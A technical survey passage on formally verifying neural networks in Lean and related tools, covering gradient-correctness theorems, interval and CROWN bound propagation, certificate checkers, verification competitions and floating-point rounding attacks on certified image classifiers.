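In TorchLean, George and colleagues make the mask part of the definition of attention, so users can state and prove that later tokens do not affect earlier outputs. A model written in TorchLean has one graph for training, differentiation and verification, and users do not need to export it to a separate verifier.

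That helps less with the many networks that already exist in PyTorch. TorchLean has a command that captures such a network's graph when the model first runs and checks the graph's structure and types, while PyTorch still does the computing. TorchLean's developers warn that these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program. Users can test the match by comparing the two on sample inputs. The gap therefore remains for imported models, although TorchLean makes it easier to see.

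*Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) defines feed-forward networks in two ways in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, proves the definitions equivalent and imports models from TensorFlow.js. The import step raises the same question of whether the imported model matches the original. TorchLean covers more, including attention and a theorem about gradients.

### Backpropagation as a theorem

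The loss is a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Training needs the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Backpropagation computes the gradient by going through the graph in reverse.

For the graph with three nodes, let $\bar v_i$ be the rate at which the output v₃ changes with $v_i$. The sweep starts with $\bar v_3 = 1$ and all other totals at 0. Each node then passes its total to its parents, multiplied by the slope of its own operation. At x = 2 the steps are:

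| Node | What it passes back | Totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| v₃ = v₁ + v₂ | 1 to v₁ and 1 to v₂ | $\bar v_1 = 1$, $\bar v_2 = 1$ |
| v₂ = ReLU(v₁) | 1 × 1 to v₁ | $\bar v_1 = 2$ |
| v₁ = 3x − 3 | 3 × 2 to x | $\bar x = 6$ |

For x above 1 the output is 6x − 6, whose slope is indeed 6. The node v₁ affects the output by two routes, so the algorithm must add the two contributions. A program that overwrote the first with the second would get a slope of 3.

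George and colleagues prove that the sweep is correct for every well-typed graph over the real numbers whose operations meet a condition:

$$\mathrm{backprop}(G, x, \bar y) = \big(D⟦G⟧(x)\big)^{\top}\,\bar y .$$

The derivative D⟦G⟧(x) is the linear map that best approximates the change in the network's output near x. The entry in row i and column j of its matrix is the rate at which output i changes with input j. The transpose of this matrix represents the adjoint map. The vector $\bar y$ contains the weight of each output in the combination being differentiated. When the only output is a single loss value, $\bar y$ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary gradient. The parameters count as inputs here, so the result includes their gradients.

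The condition, called `GraphFDerivCorrect`, concerns each operation f in the graph. Its forward rule must apply the true derivative of f, and its backward rule must apply the transpose:

$$\mathrm{JVP}_f(x;\delta x) = Df(x)\,\delta x, \qquad \mathrm{VJP}_f(x;\bar y) = Df(x)^{\top}\,\bar y .$$

A linear layer has the derivative W, so its backward rule has to multiply by $W^{\top}$.

The proof has an algebraic part and a calculus part. The algebraic part shows that pushing a small change δx forward through the graph and taking the dot product with $\bar y$ gives the same number as pulling $\bar y$ backward and taking the dot product with δx. In the example, a change of 0.1 in x becomes 0.6 at the output, while the backward pass gives 6, and 6 × 0.1 is also 0.6. The calculus part uses the chain rule to show that the forward pass computes the derivative.

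`GraphFDerivCorrect` is a hypothesis, so anyone applying the theorem must prove it for the operations in their network. The paper proves it for many common operations, including matrix multiplication, convolution, tanh and softmax along certain axes, but not for pooling or complete GPT-style models. According to TorchLean, every operator with a fixed number of inputs has since gained a proved gradient, and an automatic check fails if one is missing. The project also rejects proofs of tautologies such as `backward = backward`. This is sensible because such a theorem would have a reassuring name and a clean axiom list.

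ReLU needs special treatment at zero. In the example, v₁ is 0 at x = 1, where the output has no derivative because its slope is 3 just to the left and 6 just to the right. If a program takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, a common choice, the sweep gives 3. Mathlib's derivative function returns 0 wherever a function has no derivative, so a theorem that equated the two results unconditionally would imply that 3 = 0.

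George and colleagues avoid this with a version of the theorem for a single point x that also assumes no ReLU in the graph receives exactly zero at x. Logarithms need positive inputs, and a maximum must have no ties. Where these conditions fail, the program follows a fixed convention, and George and colleagues do not claim that the result is a derivative.

This exception can come up in training, even though a real number chosen at random is almost never exactly zero. Many images have black regions, and programmers often start the constants b at zero, so a convolution over a black patch can give exactly zero at the start of training. The conventional slope works well enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the training steps where this happens.

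### Where the calculus comes from

A proof about gradients needs facts about derivatives, which must be either proved or assumed. TorchLean takes these facts from Mathlib, but the first system of this kind had no such library.

Selsam, Liang and Dill wrote the machine-learning system Certigrad in an early version of Lean and described it in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). They wanted to find bugs that testing tends to miss. If a network trains badly, the cause may be a wrong gradient, but people usually suspect noisy data or a poor choice of model first.

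Their small example is the function log(1 + eˣ). Someone writes 1/(1 + eˣ) for its derivative and tries to prove it correct. After simplification Lean displays the remaining goal,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x},$$

which is false for most x. The failed proof exposes the bug, and the right-hand side is the correct formula.

Certigrad handles graphs in which some nodes draw random numbers. The loss is then an average over the random draws, and a single run can only estimate its gradient. The main theorem is that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average is the true gradient:

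$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{bprop}(g,\theta,X)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(g,X)\big].$$

The theorem has four hypotheses: the graph is well formed, the necessary gradients exist, the integrals exist, and the gradient can be exchanged with the integrals. The theorem applies to a network only if these hypotheses hold for it, so Selsam and colleagues also wrote a program that proves them for particular models, and used it on the model in their experiment.

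The calculus itself came from axioms. The team assumed that real numbers, integrals and gradients exist and obey the usual rules. In the first draft they deliberately left out some conditions, such as integrability, which made the axioms inconsistent. They explain the danger with the harmless-looking rule x/x = 1. Without the condition x ≠ 0, it gives

$$0 = 0\cdot 1 = 0\cdot(0/0) = (0\cdot 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1 .$$

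They finished the main proof on top of the unsound axioms and repaired the axioms afterwards. The repair added two hypotheses to the theorem but did not change the program. So the flawed proof had already been useful for finding bugs, but the theorem was not reliable evidence of anything until the repair. The repaired version still assumed that floating-point numbers behave enough like real numbers, and that Eigen, the C++ library that did the matrix arithmetic, matched the definitions in Lean. In the experiment, a network for generating handwritten digits trained as well as the same network in TensorFlow and took 7% longer per pass through the data.

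*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) builds about 2,500 lines of probability theory on Mathlib's theory of integration. Functions in Lean always return the same output for the same input, so random programs have to be translated. Earlier work turned each random draw into an integral, which Lean cannot evaluate. Tristan and colleagues instead draw all the random numbers in advance and pass them to the program as an argument. For example, a toss of a coin with a random bias can use two numbers, u₁ and u₂, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability of heads is u₁, and the toss is heads if u₂ is less than u₁. The program is then an ordinary function of u₁ and u₂, and questions about probability become questions about which pairs lead to a given result.

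With this method they proved that a very simple classifier, which compares one number with a threshold, can learn from examples and, with high probability, have small error. This is a textbook result, but they found errors and missing steps in several published proofs of it. They also proved that a statistical model used in a test for bias satisfies a fairness condition called demographic parity.

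Koonce's project shows how assumptions about calculus can disappear from a proof. Koonce (2026), in *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as co-author, presented a system that generates training programs from short descriptions of networks in Lean. Version 0.5.2 relied on 30 axioms. In *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, the book that accompanies the code, Koonce sorted them into three families:

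| Family | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| rules of calculus | 8 | the chain rule |
| derivatives of particular operations | about 11 | softmax |
| backward rules for whole layers | about 11 | convolution |

To check the axioms, Koonce trained nine tiny networks, each built around one kind of layer, and compared the loss after the first update with the loss from JAX, a library that computes gradients automatically. The differences ranged from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴. The comparison exposed a bug in the code that sets the initial weights.

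Such tests are good evidence that a formula is right for ordinary inputs, but weaker evidence that an axiom is safe, because one exceptional input is enough to make an axiom false. For example, the rule x/x = 1 would almost always pass a test on random numbers, even though it fails at x = 0.

None of the 30 axioms remains. Koonce defined partial derivatives through Mathlib, gave explicit definitions to layers that had only been names with assumed properties, and proved the old axioms as theorems. Version 0.5.5 already had no project axioms, and the current version, 0.8.0, has none either. In version 0.8.0, Koonce proves the gradients correct for five complete image networks, including ResNet-34 and a small vision transformer. The appendix to *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* describes an audit of 421 theorems that found only the three standard axioms.

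Some of those theorems prove less than their names suggest. For ReLU, max pooling and one small network, Koonce defined the backward pass as the transpose of Mathlib's derivative. The proof that it is "correct" takes a single step because both sides are the same by definition. At a kink, this backward pass returns Mathlib's default of 0. Separate, more informative theorems prove that the formula in the generated code (pass the gradient on where the input is positive, otherwise return 0) equals the derivative when no input is exactly zero.

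Koonce also addresses the export gap, with a system that prints the training program from the same Lean data structure that the theorems describe, rather than importing a graph from Python. This seems better for a new network, because there is no separate Python original that might differ. The trusted base still includes the printing of each operation, the compiler that processes the printed program, and the rounding.

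All these systems prove gradient rules once and reuse them. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) describes a command, `differentiate f`, that instead produces a new proof for each function. The command searches Mathlib for rules that fit f and returns a derivative, a domain on which it is valid, and a kernel-checked proof. For log(3/x), it returns an expression equal to −1/x and the domain x ≠ 0 and 3/x ≠ 0. It handles only functions of one variable, so it cannot yet differentiate a network with respect to its weights.

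Shahin tested the command on 500 random formulas. It succeeded on all of them, with a median time of 0.18 seconds, and every proof used only the standard axioms. One of the 500 theorems was true but useless, because its domain was empty. The formula contained the factor 84 + (−84), and the domain required a product with this factor to be non-zero. The theorem can't lead to a wrong derivative, because anyone who uses it at a point must first prove that the point is in the domain. Shahin suggests extending the command to look for one point in the domain and include it with the proof.

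## Proving bounds on a network's outputs

The standard way to prove a robustness claim is bound propagation. A program takes a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every output the network could produce from them. If the worst output in that range satisfies the property, the property holds for all of those inputs.

### Interval bounds

The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each number in the network. Each operation has a rule for computing its bounds from the bounds of its parents. For a linear layer, the smallest possible output combines the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the sizes of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, so that W = W⁺ − W⁻. The rule is

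$$l_y = W^+ l - W^- u + b, \qquad u_y = W^+ u - W^- l + b .$$

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its rule applies ReLU to both ends of the interval. The same rule works for the exponential and other increasing functions.

Here is a small network with two inputs:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and we want to prove that y is at least 0.7. The intervals are:

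| Node | Operation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x₁ + x₂ | [1.3, 1.7] |
| v₂ | x₁ − x₂ | [0.3, 0.7] |
| v₃ | ReLU(v₁) | [1.3, 1.7] |
| v₄ | ReLU(v₂) | [0.3, 0.7] |
| y | v₃ − v₄ | [0.6, 1.4] |

The lower bound on y is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, so the attempt fails. But y never gets that low, because v₃ is 1.3 only when x₁ is 0.9, and v₄ is 0.7 only when x₁ is 1.1. The intervals don't record that both nodes depend on the same x₁.

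The intervals are loose, but the method is sound, meaning that the true value of every node lies in its interval. The proof first shows, for each operation, that if the parents' values lie in their intervals, the rule gives an interval containing the operation's output. For a linear layer, this follows because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Induction along the list of nodes then extends the result to the whole graph. The inputs lie in their ranges by hypothesis. Every other node's parents come earlier in the list, so their values lie in their intervals, and by the rule for its operation, the node's value does too.

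George and colleagues prove two versions of this theorem in Lean. One covers any list of intervals in which each entry agrees with the rule applied to its parents, wherever the list came from. The other covers the intervals that TorchLean's `runIBP?` function computes. Both assume that the graph is sorted and uses only supported operations. `runIBP?` may return no interval for a node, for instance if a parameter is missing or two dimensions don't match, and the theorem then doesn't cover that node.

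### Affine bounds

Affine bounds avoid some of the looseness by bounding each node with linear functions of the inputs (plus constants) instead of fixed numbers. In the example, the inputs to both ReLUs are always positive, so each ReLU returns its input unchanged. Therefore

$$y = (x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2) = 2x_2,$$

which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The two occurrences of x₁ cancel, and we have proved that y is at least 0.7.

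The harder case is a ReLU that may be on or off. Widen the range of x₁ to [0.4, 0.8] and write z for x₁ − x₂, which now lies between −0.2 and 0.4. ReLU(z) is no longer a single linear function on this range. CROWN, a widely used method for computing affine bounds, places it between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

The upper line joins the points of the ReLU graph at z = l and z = u. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line between those points. The lower line is valid for any α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(z) is always at least 0 and at least z.

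With l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, the upper line is ⅔z + 2/15. The network subtracts this ReLU, so an upper bound on the ReLU gives a lower bound on y:

$$y \;\ge\; x_1+x_2-\tfrac23(x_1-x_2)-\tfrac{2}{15} \;=\; \tfrac13x_1+\tfrac53x_2-\tfrac2{15} \;\ge\; \tfrac23 .$$

Intervals would give only 0.4. The true minimum is 0.8, so CROWN does much better but still just fails to prove 0.7.

The upper bound on y is 1.4 − 0.2α, which equals the true maximum of 1.2 when α = 1. The variant α-CROWN searches for slopes that give tight bounds. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so the result holds even if the search is poor, though the bound may be loose.

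To prove that y is at least 0.7, we can split the region at x₁ = 0.6. In the upper half, x₁ is never less than x₂, so y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. In the lower half, z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the upper line is z/2 + 0.1, and the same calculation gives y ≥ 0.7. The two halves cover the region, so the bound holds throughout. Verifiers automate this method as branch and bound, splitting pieces again until every piece has a proof or time runs out. A variant called β-CROWN splits on whether a particular ReLU is on or off. With thousands of undecided ReLUs, the number of cases can become enormous, so much of the skill in writing a verifier is in choosing the splits.

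### An untrusted producer and a small checker

Finding good slopes and splits takes complicated optimisation code, often on a graphics processor. Checking the resulting bounds takes only simple arithmetic. TorchLean can therefore leave the search to an outside program, the producer, which writes its bounds to a file, the certificate. A checker in Lean then goes through the file. George and colleagues give the intended theorem as

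$$\mathrm{checkCert}(G,\Phi,C)=\mathrm{true} \;\Longrightarrow\; \Phi(⟦G⟧).$$

If the checker accepts certificate C for graph G and property Φ, then the function that G computes has Φ. This theorem doesn't depend on how the certificate was produced, so a bug in the producer can lead to a rejected certificate but can't get a false property accepted. Lean's kernel protects users from errors in tactics and AI-written proofs in the same way.

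Most of the mathematical work happens once, and each new network needs only computation:

| Proved once | Computed for each network and property |
|---|---|
| The rule for each operation is sound | Bounds for every node |
| Sound rules give sound bounds on any sorted graph | Slopes and splits |
| If the bounds satisfy certain inequalities, the property holds | Whether this network's bounds satisfy them |
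| An accepted certificate implies the property | Whether the checker accepts this certificate |

For each node, the checker confirms that the shapes match and that the parents come earlier. It then recomputes the bounds from the parents' bounds and compares them with those in the certificate. In the basic interval format, the certificate's interval may be wider than the recomputed one but not narrower. For v₄ in the example, [0.2, 0.8] would pass and [0.35, 0.7] would fail. If the producer has split the region, the checker must also confirm that the pieces cover all of it. Otherwise a certificate could leave out the piece where the property fails.

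The format for α- and β-CROWN also includes the slopes and, optionally, a label marking each ReLU as on, off or undecided. The checker accepts the label "on" only if the interval for the ReLU's input contains no negative numbers. It rounds all the numbers to a fixed grid and requires the producer's bounds to match its own.

George and colleagues have proved more of the implication for some kinds of certificate than for others. Their theorems for whole graphs concern intervals. They describe the coverage for affine bounds as mixed, with proved rules for only some operations. A user with a certificate therefore has to check whether the proofs cover every operation in the graph.

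LeanDojo recommends that a robustness statement name the graph, the parameters, the input region and the label. This detail is useful because a certificate applies to only one set of parameters, so any further training makes it out of date.

### TorchLean's results

George and colleagues tried several methods on 30 properties of fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. A Python script converts each network and property from the formats used in the verification competition, and Lean then returns "safe" or "unknown".

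| Method | Where it ran | Safe, out of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with imported slopes | Lean | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | outside producer, CPU | 13 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN | outside producer, GPU | 13 | 7.67 s |

Intervals unsurprisingly settled no properties, since the looseness in the small example builds up over several wide layers. The imported slopes saved time but settled no further properties. George and colleagues suggest that further progress would need tighter bounds in the middle layers, or splits. The properties marked "unknown" may be true or false.

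The Lean total for these properties is 6, not 13, because the producer's bounds become TorchLean claims only after the Lean checker has replayed them.

Another experiment used a linear classifier for digit images of 8 × 8 pixels, with ε = 0.02. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and a Lean checker certified 318 of the 360 as robust, taking 0.032 milliseconds per image on average. The checker certifies an image only if the lower bound on the chosen label's score exceeds the upper bounds on all the other scores. A linear classifier is the easiest case because it has no ReLUs, but this test is still stricter than necessary. It bounds the scores separately although they depend on the same pixels, as the intervals did for v₃ and v₄, so some of the 42 uncertified images may also be robust. Bounding the difference between two scores directly would be exact for a linear classifier.

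The controller case uses a function V that must decrease as the system moves, here in continuous time. Away from the target state, V must not be negative and its rate of change must be at most some negative number. An outside program trains a controller and a candidate V. A second stage searches for states that violate the conditions and adjusts the networks to remove the violations. To certify the result, one divides the region into boxes and computes bounds on V and its rate of change for each box.

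The figures that George and colleagues report mostly concern the second stage. The Python and TorchLean runs started from the same first-stage weights. Python took about 0.015 seconds to check ten candidate states and found a positive loss at nine of them, which in this kind of search marks a failure of the conditions. TorchLean found a positive loss at seven, but took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long, because it ran an explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic written in Lean. TorchLean also computed an upper bound of about 0.187 on the loss over a small box, which doesn't rule out a failure inside the box because it is above zero. The experiment shows that the workflow can run in Lean, but these numbers don't certify a controller.

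The last case concerns networks trained to solve differential equations. The example is Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow:

$$u_t + u\,u_x - \nu\,u_{xx} = 0 .$$

Here u is the network's output, ν is a constant, and the subscripts denote derivatives with respect to time t and position x. A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately, and the residual is the value of the left-hand side, which would be zero for an exact solution. TorchLean bounds the residual by computing intervals for u and its derivatives and then combining them. Suppose on some region u lies in [0.5, 0.6], uₓ in [−0.2, −0.1], uₜ in [0.06, 0.1] and uₓₓ in [−0.1, 0.1], with ν = 0.1. The product u·uₓ then lies in [−0.12, −0.05] and the last term in [−0.01, 0.01], so the residual lies in [−0.07, 0.06].

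The theorem about backpropagation doesn't give the second derivative. George and colleagues avoid differentiating the backward pass, which can contain abrupt switches, and instead use separate rules for smooth operations such as tanh. These rules carry bounds on first and second derivatives forward through the graph. A small residual shows only that the network nearly satisfies the equation, and a further argument is needed to show that its output is close to the true solution.

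### Kernel theorems and program runs

In their appendix, George and colleagues use "proved" for a Lean theorem and "checked" for a run of an executable checker written in Lean. The difference is important for an axiom audit.

The MNIST results come from running a program that used Lean's runtime `Float` type, which holds 64-bit floating-point numbers. Code outside Lean's logic does the arithmetic on these numbers, and the kernel cannot compute with them, so a printed "safe" is not a kernel-checked theorem about the network. The digit results also come from running an executable checker. For the controller and the differential equation, George and colleagues sketch checks that take floating-point bounds and return true or false. The accompanying theorems have the form "if these bounds are sound and satisfy these inequalities, the property holds". Such a theorem can have a clean axiom list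 because the soundness of the bounds is one of its hypotheses.

For comparison, here is a kernel theorem about the small network with its original ranges:

```lean
theorem y_bound (x₁ x₂ : ℝ) (h₁ : 9/10 ≤ x₁)
    (h₂ : 4/10 ≤ x₂) (h₃ : x₂ ≤ 6/10) :
    7/10 ≤ max (x₁ + x₂) 0 - max (x₁ - x₂) 0 := by
  have a : 0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ := by linarith
  have b : 0 ≤ x₁ - x₂ := by linarith
  rw [max_eq_left a, max_eq_left b]
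  linarith
```

The lines `a` and `b` show that both ReLUs are on, `rw` removes them, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, finishes the proof. The upper limit on x₁ is unnecessary. An audit of `y_bound` would show only standard axioms, and the statement contains the whole network and input region.

Nobody would write such a proof by hand for a network with thousands of ReLUs. A practical route is to prove a checker sound and then establish that it returns "true" on a particular certificate. What an audit shows depends on how Lean establishes the second part:

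| How Lean gets the checker's answer | What an axiom audit of the result shows |
|---|---|
| The kernel evaluates the checker, using exact fractions or another number type defined in Lean | The axioms behind the soundness theorem, normally just the standard ones |
| Native evaluation | The same axioms, plus one with `_native` in its name |
| Someone runs the checker as a program and reads its output | Nothing, because there is no theorem about this network to audit |

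The reported MNIST and digit results belong in the last row. An auditor can run `#print axioms` on the general interval theorem. Finding no unexpected axioms supports the method, but it doesn't show whether a particular run used the right file or computed the right answer.

Native evaluation would turn a run into a theorem, but with runtime floats the theorem would only establish that the floating-point program returned "true". TorchLean's *Floating Point and Native Boundaries* treats real numbers, rounded numbers and runtime floats as different objects, and requires a further theorem or an explicit assumption to carry a claim from one to another. This matters in the split example, where the bound on the lower half was exactly 0.7, so a rounding error in the last digit could change the answer.

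The label "Lean-verified" in the MNIST table's caption seems too strong for the checked rows. Most readers will take it to mean that the kernel has accepted a proof about each network, which hasn't happened here. A small program that follows a method with a soundness proof does still deserve more confidence than a large optimiser.

### Exact certificates for Marabou

Marabou, a verifier that combines linear equations with splits on ReLUs, comes closer to the ideal. It looks for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input, but showing that no such input exists requires a certificate.

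Take the small network with the wider range for x₁, and look for an input that makes y at most 0.7. The first ReLU is always on, so Marabou needs to split only on the second:

- If it is on, then y − 2x₂ = 0. But y is at most 0.7 and 2x₂ is at least 0.8, so the left-hand side is at most −0.1.
- If it is off, then y − x₁ − x₂ = 0. Again the left-hand side is at most 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1.

Both cases are impossible, so there is no such input. A real network has many variables and equations, written together as Ax = 0, with lower bounds l and upper bounds u on the variables. The certificate for each case is then a vector w that contains one multiplier per equation. It must satisfy

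$$w^{\top}A\,x < 0 \quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } l \le x \le u .$$

Any solution would make the left-hand side 0, so no solution exists. A version of Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a w exists whenever the linear constraints have no solution. Finding w may take a sophisticated solver, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check a certificate of this type grows linearly with the number of non-zero entries in the matrix and the length of the fractions. The full certificate is a tree of splits with a vector at each leaf. Each leaf is quick to check, but the tree can have a very large number of leaves.

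An earlier checker for Marabou's certificates, written in C++, had no correctness proof and used floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), replaced it with a checker written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. They proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints at the root of the tree have no solution. The proof applies to the same code that runs, and that code uses exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors.

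On two benchmarks, the Imandra checker took on average about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking. This slowdown seems modest for a checker that uses exact arithmetic and has a soundness proof, and smaller certificates can reduce it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes methods for removing facts that a verifier learned during its search but did not need for the final proof. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but increased verification time by 7% to 20%.

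Users still have to trust Imandra itself, including the way it runs the checker. The theorem also starts from a list of equations, so a mistake in translating the network into equations would go unnoticed. Desmartin and colleagues handle only networks built from linear layers and ReLUs. The approach could extend to other piecewise-linear functions, but softmax and tanh are not piecewise linear. TorchLean supports a much wider range of operations, but its guarantees for individual results are weaker.

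### The scale of unverified tools

The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, shows roughly what tools can do without producing proofs checked by a theorem prover. In the 2025 round, tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each incorrect one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the regular track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding counterexamples in the other 1,082. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. The best tools increasingly use linear bound propagation with branch and bound, both described above, on graphics processors.

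The gap between these tools and Lean is very large, although parameter counts can exaggerate it. Some networks in the regular track had as many as 68 million parameters, but they belong to a family of image generators with only five inputs that vary. A region with five dimensions is much easier to split than one with thousands. The overall totals also don't show which of the large networks each tool verified.

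The competition's results also show why certificates would be useful. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. But if a tool wrongly reports that a property holds and no other tool finds a counterexample, the mistake goes unnoticed.

Under the strict standard for counterexamples, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 results as incorrect or missing a counterexample, 55 of them from SobolBox. That tool relies on sampling, and its developer describes its "safe" answers as unsound. The organisers also tried a standard that allowed an error of one millionth, because some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. This raised the total to 495 across five tools, 437 of them from SobolBox, because accepting more counterexamples shows more "safe" answers to be wrong. α,β-CROWN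 had no incorrect results under either standard, though this is only evidence from testing.

Two benchmarks test the verifiers. In SoundnessBench, every instance has a counterexample that ordinary attacks have trouble finding, so a "safe" answer probably means the verifier has a bug. The other benchmark turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks. These tests can catch an unsound verifier, but they cannot confirm its answer on a new network, which a certificate could do. Kaulen and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require verifiers to produce a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists.

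## Floating-point arithmetic and GPU execution

In the 2025 verification competition, a counterexample worked on one machine and failed on another. The network and the input were the same, so the machines must have done the arithmetic differently. Most theorems about networks concern real numbers, but networks in use run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision.

### Rounding and the order of operations

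A 32-bit float is a number in binary scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits after the leading 1. That makes 24 significant binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. Just above that point, only even numbers are available. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 falls halfway between two floats, and the usual rule breaks the tie in favour of 16,777,216. Therefore

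$$(16777216 + 1) - 16777216 = 0, \qquad (16777216 - 16777216) + 1 = 1 .$$

Both expressions equal 1 over the real numbers. If a classifier computes its margin by the first expression, a theorem over the reals can correctly establish that the margin is positive, but the program will still report a tie. With 64-bit floats, the same happens at 2⁵³.

Every linear layer adds long lists of numbers. A simple CPU program adds them from left to right, while a GPU divides them among many threads that work at the same time and then combines the partial sums. Take the numbers 16777216, 1, −16777216 and 1, whose true sum is 2. Adding from left to right gives 1, because rounding drops the first 1. If one thread adds the first and third numbers while another adds the second and fourth, the result is 0 + 2 = 2. As George and colleagues point out, the order in some GPU sums can vary from run to run, so a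 network may give different outputs for the same input.

Processors can also differ in how often they round. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), which presents a Lean library for floating-point arithmetic, gives an example with 16 significant binary digits. The exact value of (1 + 2⁻⁹)(1 − 2⁻⁹) − 1 is −2⁻¹⁸. A "fused" multiply-add instruction rounds only once, after the addition, and returns this exact value. Separate multiply and add instructions round the product to 1 first, so the result is 0.

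### Attacks on verified networks

Such differences are usually tiny, so an attacker needs an input for which a tiny difference changes the label. Jia and Rinard showed how to find such an input in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that turns a robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver.

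They first darkened an image to the point where MIPVerify still certified it but would not have if the brightness factor were another ten-millionth lower. Next, they used the verifier to find the input with the smallest margin in the certified region. They then made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that input, keeping those that lowered the margin, until rounding errors made the margin negative.

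Jia and Rinard looked for misclassified images inside regions that MIPVerify had certified. They started from 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and ran each network with five of PyTorch's convolution methods, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. They found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

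The attack deliberately starts from images at the edge of robustness, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are wrong. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, since its looser bounds happened to leave room for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard also built a network in which one score was the constant 10⁻⁷ and the other was a ReLU that should always return 0. Despite its looser bounds, CROWN certified this network as robust, but a rounding error slightly above 10⁻⁷ reversed the label under all five methods.

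That network also shows why proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for ε = 0.09999 isn't enough. A network can multiply its rounding errors by any constant, so no fixed margin is safe for every network.

MIPVerify's solver also rounds, so these failures combine errors in the verifier with errors in the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) separates the two. It defines a verifier as theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output computed in exact real arithmetic, even though the verifier computes with floats. A verifier is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program might produce.

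A four-term sum shows the difference:

$$1 + 1 + 16777216 - 16777216 .$$

In single precision, evaluating 1 + 1 + 16777216 − 16777216 from left to right is exact at every step and gives 2. Interval arithmetic in the same order gives [2, 2], which is correct for real numbers. But a program that starts with 16777216 and then adds the ones loses both to rounding and returns 0, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows the deployed program's exact order and rounding. They also prove that if the program may use any order, then whatever order the verifier chooses, its bounds will fail for some sum.

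Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not account for floating-point rounding when the network runs. For example, the equations that the Imandra checker verifies for Marabou still describe a network that computes with real numbers.

To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues took a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy and added neurons that compute sums like the one above. An unexpected result switches on a backdoor, and accuracy falls to 0.11%. For one of these networks, accuracy depended on the software library, the processor and the number of images per batch:

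| Images per batch | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The parameters are identical throughout the table. All eight verifiers in the study caught this backdoor but missed two others, one triggered by a change between 32-bit and 64-bit floats and one by a few unusual orders of addition. None of the eight environments in the table triggered the second of the missed backdoors, so for that network the danger remains theoretical.

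Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce neurons like these. The results matter most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a verifier to check it. For a team that trained its own network and has comfortable margins, an export error seems more likely to cause problems than rounding.

Practical soundness is also easier to reach if loose bounds are acceptable. A standard result in numerical analysis is that summing n 32-bit floats in any order gives an error of at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, provided nothing overflows. For the four-term example, this allows an error of about 6, so the interval becomes roughly [−4, 8], which contains both 2 and 0. Winograd convolution would need its own bound because it changes the calculation, not only the order of summation.

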